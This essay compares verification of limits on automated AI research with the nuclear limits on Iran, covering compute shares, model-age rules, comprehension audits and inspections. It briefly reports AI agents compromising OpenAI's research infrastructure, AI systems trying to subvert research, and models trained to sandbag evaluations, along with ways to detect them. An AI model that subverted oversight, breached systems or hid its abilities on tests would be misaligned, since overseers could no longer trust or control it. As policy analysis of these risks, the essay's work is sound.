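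According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since data on which methods work would help a competitor. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to it, researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to put it together.

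Cotra nevertheless concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration was clear from internal models, so a foreign government that tested every public model might have missed it.

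### Interns, tasks and spending

OpenAI has published more about its research than its policy requires. In September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern sounds similar to the assistant in OpenAI's High threshold, but OpenAI presented it as a goal achieved and did not tie it to that safety threshold. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at the same time asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

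OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, a second post with the same main title, examined where the agents' performance remained uneven. Without help, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

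The average success rate across such different tasks can change even if the agents do not. If these were the only two kinds of work, a mix with 39 percent monitoring would give a success rate of 46 percent. Raising the share of monitoring to 60 percent would lift the rate to 57 percent with the same agents. The rate can also fall, since researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder tasks.

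OpenAI's September figures are also uncertain because the company used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the tasks the system could not judge. For example, if half of 100 clear tasks succeeded and another 50 were unclear, the true success rate could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

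Use of the agents has also grown quickly. At the start of 2026 the median researcher used them only modestly, but by mid-August the median was over $600 of AI a day at list prices. In November Udinmwen reported daily bills of up to $23,000 for top researchers. Spending shows how much researchers rely on AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

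Deciding what to research is probably one of the harder tasks. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people still set the company's research priorities. Zinner reports that Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers.

All of this is consistent with METR's estimate, because a company can double its pace while people still supply the main ideas and AI builds and runs the experiments. But a government trying to determine whether a rival had crossed a line would reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure it used. Anthropic reported that its newest released model was not close to replacing its researchers, although by METR's estimate the company had probably already doubled its pace.

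Both kinds of line may become harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to messier work.

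### A pause with a different cause

OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, though for reasons unrelated to any threshold for automated research. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that its new Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and moved work on that model to more secure systems.

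These events were much easier to recognize than a gradual rise in the speed of research, because a breach has a date and engineers can investigate what happened. OpenAI responded quickly, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59 percent in the week after the new restrictions.

After OpenAI restricted one model, its researchers shifted most of that computing power to other models. Those models' share of the work rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop, so the total in the workloads OpenAI analyzed was largely unchanged.

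## What the nuclear record implies for a limit on automated AI research

Iran made a similar switch in 2013, when it kept its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent below Netanyahu's limit while installing thousands of centrifuges. OpenAI was securing a model rather than evading a rule, but in both cases the work moved to a part of the program that the restriction did not cover. The rest of the nuclear record applies to AI only to the extent that automated research resembles enrichment.

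### Uranium and AI research compared

| Feature | Uranium enrichment | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One percentage, which a sample reveals | Many indicators, which can disagree |
| Physical stock | Uranium | Chips; models and methods are easy to copy |
| Inspector | The IAEA, under treaty | No international body; some companies invite evaluators |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel, mostly up to 5 percent; almost none at 60 percent | The most capable models are also products |
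| Actors | One state program at a time | Many companies in at least two rival states |
| Source of each advance | A government's decision | Mostly competition for customers |

Inspectors can determine an enrichment level from a swab, but tracking the automation of AI research takes several measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including the share of research spending that goes to computing power, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert research. It recommends using them together because each can mislead. For example, headcount might fall as AI takes over research, but a company close to full automation could still be hiring, because people become more valuable while a few tasks still need them.

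Chips are a closer counterpart to uranium than AI models are, because a state that ships uranium abroad no longer has it, while a company that deletes a model may have kept a copy. The supply of chips is also easier to control than that of centrifuges in one respect. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, points out that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML builds about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, while a centrifuge builder can usually turn to Western, Chinese or Russian suppliers. But companies already own many chips that nobody monitors well. They can also use those chips to develop better AI, whereas having a bomb does not help a state build another.

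Iran had almost no civilian use for uranium enriched to 60 percent, so its stockpile suggested that it was pursuing more than reactor fuel. No level of AI research ability is suspicious in the same way, because customers pay for the same programming skill that speeds up AI research. Iran's enrichment level also rose only when its government decided to raise it. AI companies advance because they compete, and a government that wanted to stop at a certain level would have to restrain them. A foreign rival could therefore mistake a company's product launch for a deliberate challenge by its government, or a government project for a commercial product.

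The number of developers adds to the difficulty. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models in a 2025 article for AI Frontiers, and the Modern War Institute essay treats private and open-source development as a key difference from the early nuclear age. The United States and Israel also never had to obey the limits they set for Iran, whereas under MAIM the United States and China would each have to hold back its own companies. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, Chinese companies would catch up in about a year if American companies halted alone.

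### Where the gains fall

A state has done about nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade by the time it reaches 20 percent. In AI research the largest gains may come at the other end. Suppose a project takes researchers 100 weeks, and AI takes over a share f of the work and does it almost instantly. If people do the rest at their old pace, one task after another, the project takes 100 × (1 − f) weeks, and the speed-up is

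S = 1/(1 − f)

Research then goes 2 times faster at 50 percent automation, 10 times faster at 90 percent and 100 times faster at 99 percent. Automating the next 9 percent of the work therefore multiplies the speed by as much as automating the first 90 percent did.

Each percentage point saves one week, however, whether it is the first or the last. A company that wants one particular result sooner therefore gains as much from the first ten points as from the last ten, but a rival concerned about how much research the company can do in a year should worry mainly about the last ten.

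The formula is an illustration and rests on strong assumptions. It ignores shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, both of which Chan and colleagues expect to reduce the speed-up. If computer experiments take 20 of the 100 weeks and AI cannot shorten them, research can go at most five times faster. Automation also creates new work for people, such as checking the AI's work. At 90 percent automation, five weeks of checking would lower the speed-up from 10 to about 6.7.

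The formula also treats the list of tasks as fixed, but companies can redesign their research around AI. They can check a sample of experiments instead of every one, let several people work in parallel, or favor ideas that need little human judgment. If a company at 90 percent automation cuts the remaining ten weeks of human work to two, it goes from 10 times faster to 50 times faster without automating any more tasks. Much of the gain could therefore arrive well before 99 percent, and an outsider who counted automated tasks would miss it. Some of this redesign is already happening. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an OpenAI researcher who recalled that people were still reading the code about a generation of models earlier.

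The same paper shows how much depends on what counts as automated. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work, and at least collaborated in more than 90 percent. The formula gives speed-ups of about 1.4 and 10 for these two figures. Neither is a prediction, because AI does not instantly finish the tasks it leads or collaborates on, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If a treaty capped the automated share at 50 percent, Anthropic would be well below the limit if only work led by AI counted, and far above it if collaboration also counted.

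*AI breakout time* gives another reason to worry about the final stretch. Each new model helps researchers build the next one, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous system should be quicker than going from 60 to 80. Suppose that automating each further percentage point takes five weeks of research at human speed, and that research speeds up as the formula predicts. Going from 60 to 80 percent automation would then take 30 weeks, and going from 80 to 100 would take 10. But the last tasks may well be the hardest. If the work needed for each point doubled every time the remaining share halved, the two effects would cancel and automation would advance at a steady rate.

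The essay contrasts AI with uranium on the grounds that every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work to produce. This is true at a fixed enrichment level, but raising the level also goes fastest at the end. Both programs could therefore finish quickly, enrichment because little work remains and AI because research has sped up.

A limit on enrichment has to be very low to leave most of the enrichment work undone. By the formula, a limit on automation could be higher, since a company that has automated 50 percent of its research has only doubled its speed. But the limit would have to come well before 90 percent, partly because errors in measuring the automated share matter more at high percentages. An inspector who estimates the share at 95 percent, give or take three points, cannot tell whether the company is working 12.5 times as fast or 50 times as fast.

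### Several limits instead of one

The 2015 deal's set of limits closed the gap that Netanyahu's line had left, and Iran kept to it for three and a half years. Iran later stopped at 60 percent enrichment for longer than that, which is the best evidence against preferring a set of limits to a single one. But Iran gave up little by stopping there, and it abandoned the deal's limits only after the United States had left the deal, which no choice of limits could have prevented. A set of limits is better at closing ways around a single limit than at keeping governments committed to it.

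For AI, the bundle might consist of rules about computing power. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave 5 percent for improving their models. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, goes further and would combine limits on training with chip tracking and restrictions on research.

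A company could get around the 70 percent rule by selling computing power to a friendly firm that uses it to generate training data, then buying that data. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. A company could also relabel ordinary research as safety research. Mandatory publication is meant to make this pointless, because competitors would get the results for free.

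AI Futures Project also proposes a rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. It recommends choosing either this rule or the compute shares. Iran's behavior in 2013 is a reason to consider both. The shares limit only how much computing power goes into research, and the age rule limits only how good the AI researchers are. The group expects fixed shares to slow progress mostly at low levels of capability, when extra time is worth least, and the age rule to slow it mostly at high levels.

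Auditors working inside the companies could check either rule, with help from whistleblowers. An agreement between the United States and China would need stronger checks, because each government could help its companies cheat and the two would have to agree on the auditors. AI Futures Project wants these to include hardware checks, such as taps on data-center networks, and says engineers need to develop them quickly.

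### Time to a dangerous capability

*AI breakout time* borrows the main idea of the Iran nuclear deal, which was to keep Iran a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The paper defines the danger as fully autonomous AI research or the ability to carry out biological attacks, and proposes keeping permitted models at least two to three years away from both. One year would give governments time to react, and the rest would be a margin for error. Negotiators could then trade one restriction for another, such as accepting a more capable model if each company had half as many chips.

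Iran's breakout time stopped being a useful guide once it fell to a few weeks or less, because it then hardly changed while the country's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

AI may already have reached that point. The essay puts fully autonomous AI research only one or two years away. If so, the industry has already passed a limit of two to three years. The author's instinct is to destroy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would be compellence in Schelling's sense, and inspectors could not be sure that no copies survived. The best freely downloadable models, which nobody can recall, are only six to eight months behind the leading ones by the essay's estimate.

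Physicists can calculate breakout time for uranium from a formula, although they argue about the inputs. There is no agreed formula for AI. Within AI Futures Project alone, median forecasts in August for the full automation of coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. If companies were required to stay at least two years away from that milestone, they would already be in breach according to the earliest forecast, but would have more than a year to spare according to the latest.

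Evaluators with access to unreleased models would probably have to make the estimate, and a developer could mislead them by training a model to do badly on tests. AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could detect this by retraining the model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. It would be harder to catch a company that built one system to plan research and another to run experiments, then kept them apart until it was ready, as states can do with the parts of a bomb.

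### Small penalties for small steps

Governments are more willing to impose a penalty when it is proportionate to the violation. Reagan could punish Pakistan for enriching above 5 percent only by risking the war effort in Afghanistan, and the parties to the 2015 Iran deal could restore either all of the UN sanctions or none. But the other side may be able to tolerate a proportionate penalty, as Iran did when it kept installing centrifuges through three rounds of UN sanctions.

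In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Several responses propose limits that can be adjusted. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, prefers rising caps or variable-rate taxes to a single pause that might come too early. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that companies that cross a threshold move computing power from risky automated research to serving customers or making AI safer. The companies would keep much of their revenue, so a regulator would have less reason to hesitate than Reagan did.

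Bodkin and colleagues describe escalating penalties in more detail. Their auditors would pick an experiment or a change to a model's training and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help. If those people did not understand the work well enough, they would have to pause its development, and any release that depended on it, until they did. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw what it had already released.

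Such audits could help enforce the red line that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A company can technically comply by having somebody approve work that nobody has read. If the approver has to understand the work, the rule also limits how fast research can go. Suppose people need five weeks to understand a project that used to take 100 weeks. By the formula, research can then go at most 20 times faster, no matter how much of the other work AI does.

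The auditors would check only a sample of the work. For a trial, Bodkin and colleagues recommend at least 22 audits, enough for a 90 percent chance of finding a failure if a tenth of all work would fail. If only 2 percent would fail, the chance drops to about 36 percent, so a company could probably hide one important project. Bodkin and colleagues respond that large projects need a lot of computing power, which companies already track. Tracking is a good safeguard against a rogue team, but a weaker one if the company's managers are hiding the project. No company has tried the audits yet.

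### Events that outsiders can see

Iran gave notice of each increase in its enrichment level, but other governments did not think any increase was worth a war. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests were unmistakable but late, coming 13 years after American experts apparently thought the country could trust an untested weapon. A visible event makes it possible to enforce a limit, but governments also need a reason to act and enough time to do so.

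For AI, outsiders might watch for the construction of a very large data center, a huge purchase of chips, or the expulsion of evaluators. The date a model finished training is less visible, but it is definite. The nine-month rule depends only on a model's age, so nobody has to judge how capable the model is. AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt that AI research will speed itself up have little reason to object, because on their view the rule would have little downside. Auditors would need to see which model did which work. A developer could still improve the software around an old model, or claim that a substantially retrained model was only an update.

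A foreign government without auditors would have to rely on monitoring chips and data centers. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other side's cooperation. Such monitoring would miss the better algorithms that Arnold worries about. One of Chan and colleagues' metrics tracks these algorithms by measuring how much less computing power a given level of performance needs each year. If the requirement halves every year, then after three years a fixed cap on computing power allows work that would have needed eight times as much at the start. The authorities would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would put companies over the limit even if they had changed nothing.

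### Keeping inspectors in place

Since the June 2025 bombing of Iran, inspectors have been unable to account for enough uranium for about ten bombs. Anyone who plans to enforce a limit by force should weigh the risk of a similar loss of knowledge. An attack doesn't always have this effect. Syria had hidden its reactor at al-Kibar from inspectors, so they had no record of it to lose when Israel destroyed it in 2007. Governments that value inspectors' access highly also give the other side leverage, because it can threaten to withhold that access, and Iran used inspections in this way from 2021 onward.

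Access to AI companies is easier to lose, because outside evaluators mostly depend on the companies' consent. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. But some evaluators also depend on the companies for revenue, which gives those evaluators a reason not to report bad news. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by someone the company did not choose. A company could also give auditors full access to the projects it declared and do its most sensitive work elsewhere.

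A threat of sabotage makes inspection harder. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to open their AI projects to inspection, but the attacks they list include insiders tampering with a model or its training data. A company that expects such an attack will be suspicious of everyone with access to its systems, especially inspectors sent by a rival government. The paper suggests using AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether the project complied. This could reduce the risk of leaks. However, the paper calls the idea speculative, and the company would need to be sure that the AI inspector did nothing beyond examining the code and reporting the result.

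States could also agree that shutting inspectors out is itself a violation. Inspectors would know at once that it had happened, but they might not notice a tenfold speed-up in research right away. Iran's example suggests that a government would test such a rule gradually, by removing some cameras first and refusing some visits later.

### Leaving the line vague

The attacks on Iran also support nearly the opposite conclusion. Israel and the United States had not announced a limit at the stock or enrichment level Iran had reached when they attacked. A government that watched this may decide that no level close to a bomb is safe, and stay further back than any announced limit would have kept it. A rival can go almost up to a precise limit and stop, as Iran did twice. A precise limit may also be badly placed. A researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that any threshold set in advance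 would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

A threat of attack deters a step only if taking the step makes an attack more likely. Suppose a government believes it faces a 40 percent chance of attack by its rival if it fully automates AI research and a 5 percent chance if it stops short. Stopping short then lowers the risk by 35 percentage points. If the government concludes from Iran's experience that stopping short still carries a 30 percent risk, holding back lowers the risk by only 10 points, and the government may prefer to hide the project or finish it quickly. A vague limit can therefore weaken deterrence even though it makes the government more afraid of an attack.

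Vagueness is also more dangerous between nuclear powers. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center over an advance it had never called unacceptable, China might see the attack as the start of a wider war. Fear of such an attack would also add to the pressure to strike first that Arnold describes.

IFP thinks precise thresholds could also make political compromise easier between people with different forecasts, since those who expect no dangerous acceleration would not expect to reach the thresholds. Another interviewee, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

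Governments could specify exactly which activities they would leave alone, without saying how they would respond to others. The United States and China might promise, for example, not to sabotage any data center that inspectors had confirmed was only serving customers, and leave open how they would respond to research beyond an agreed scale. A developer could still gradually expand its research where the response was undefined, but its government would have a safe position to return to. The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran something similar, with exact limits and relief from sanctions for as long as it observed them, but Trump withdrew from the deal while Iran was still observing the limits.
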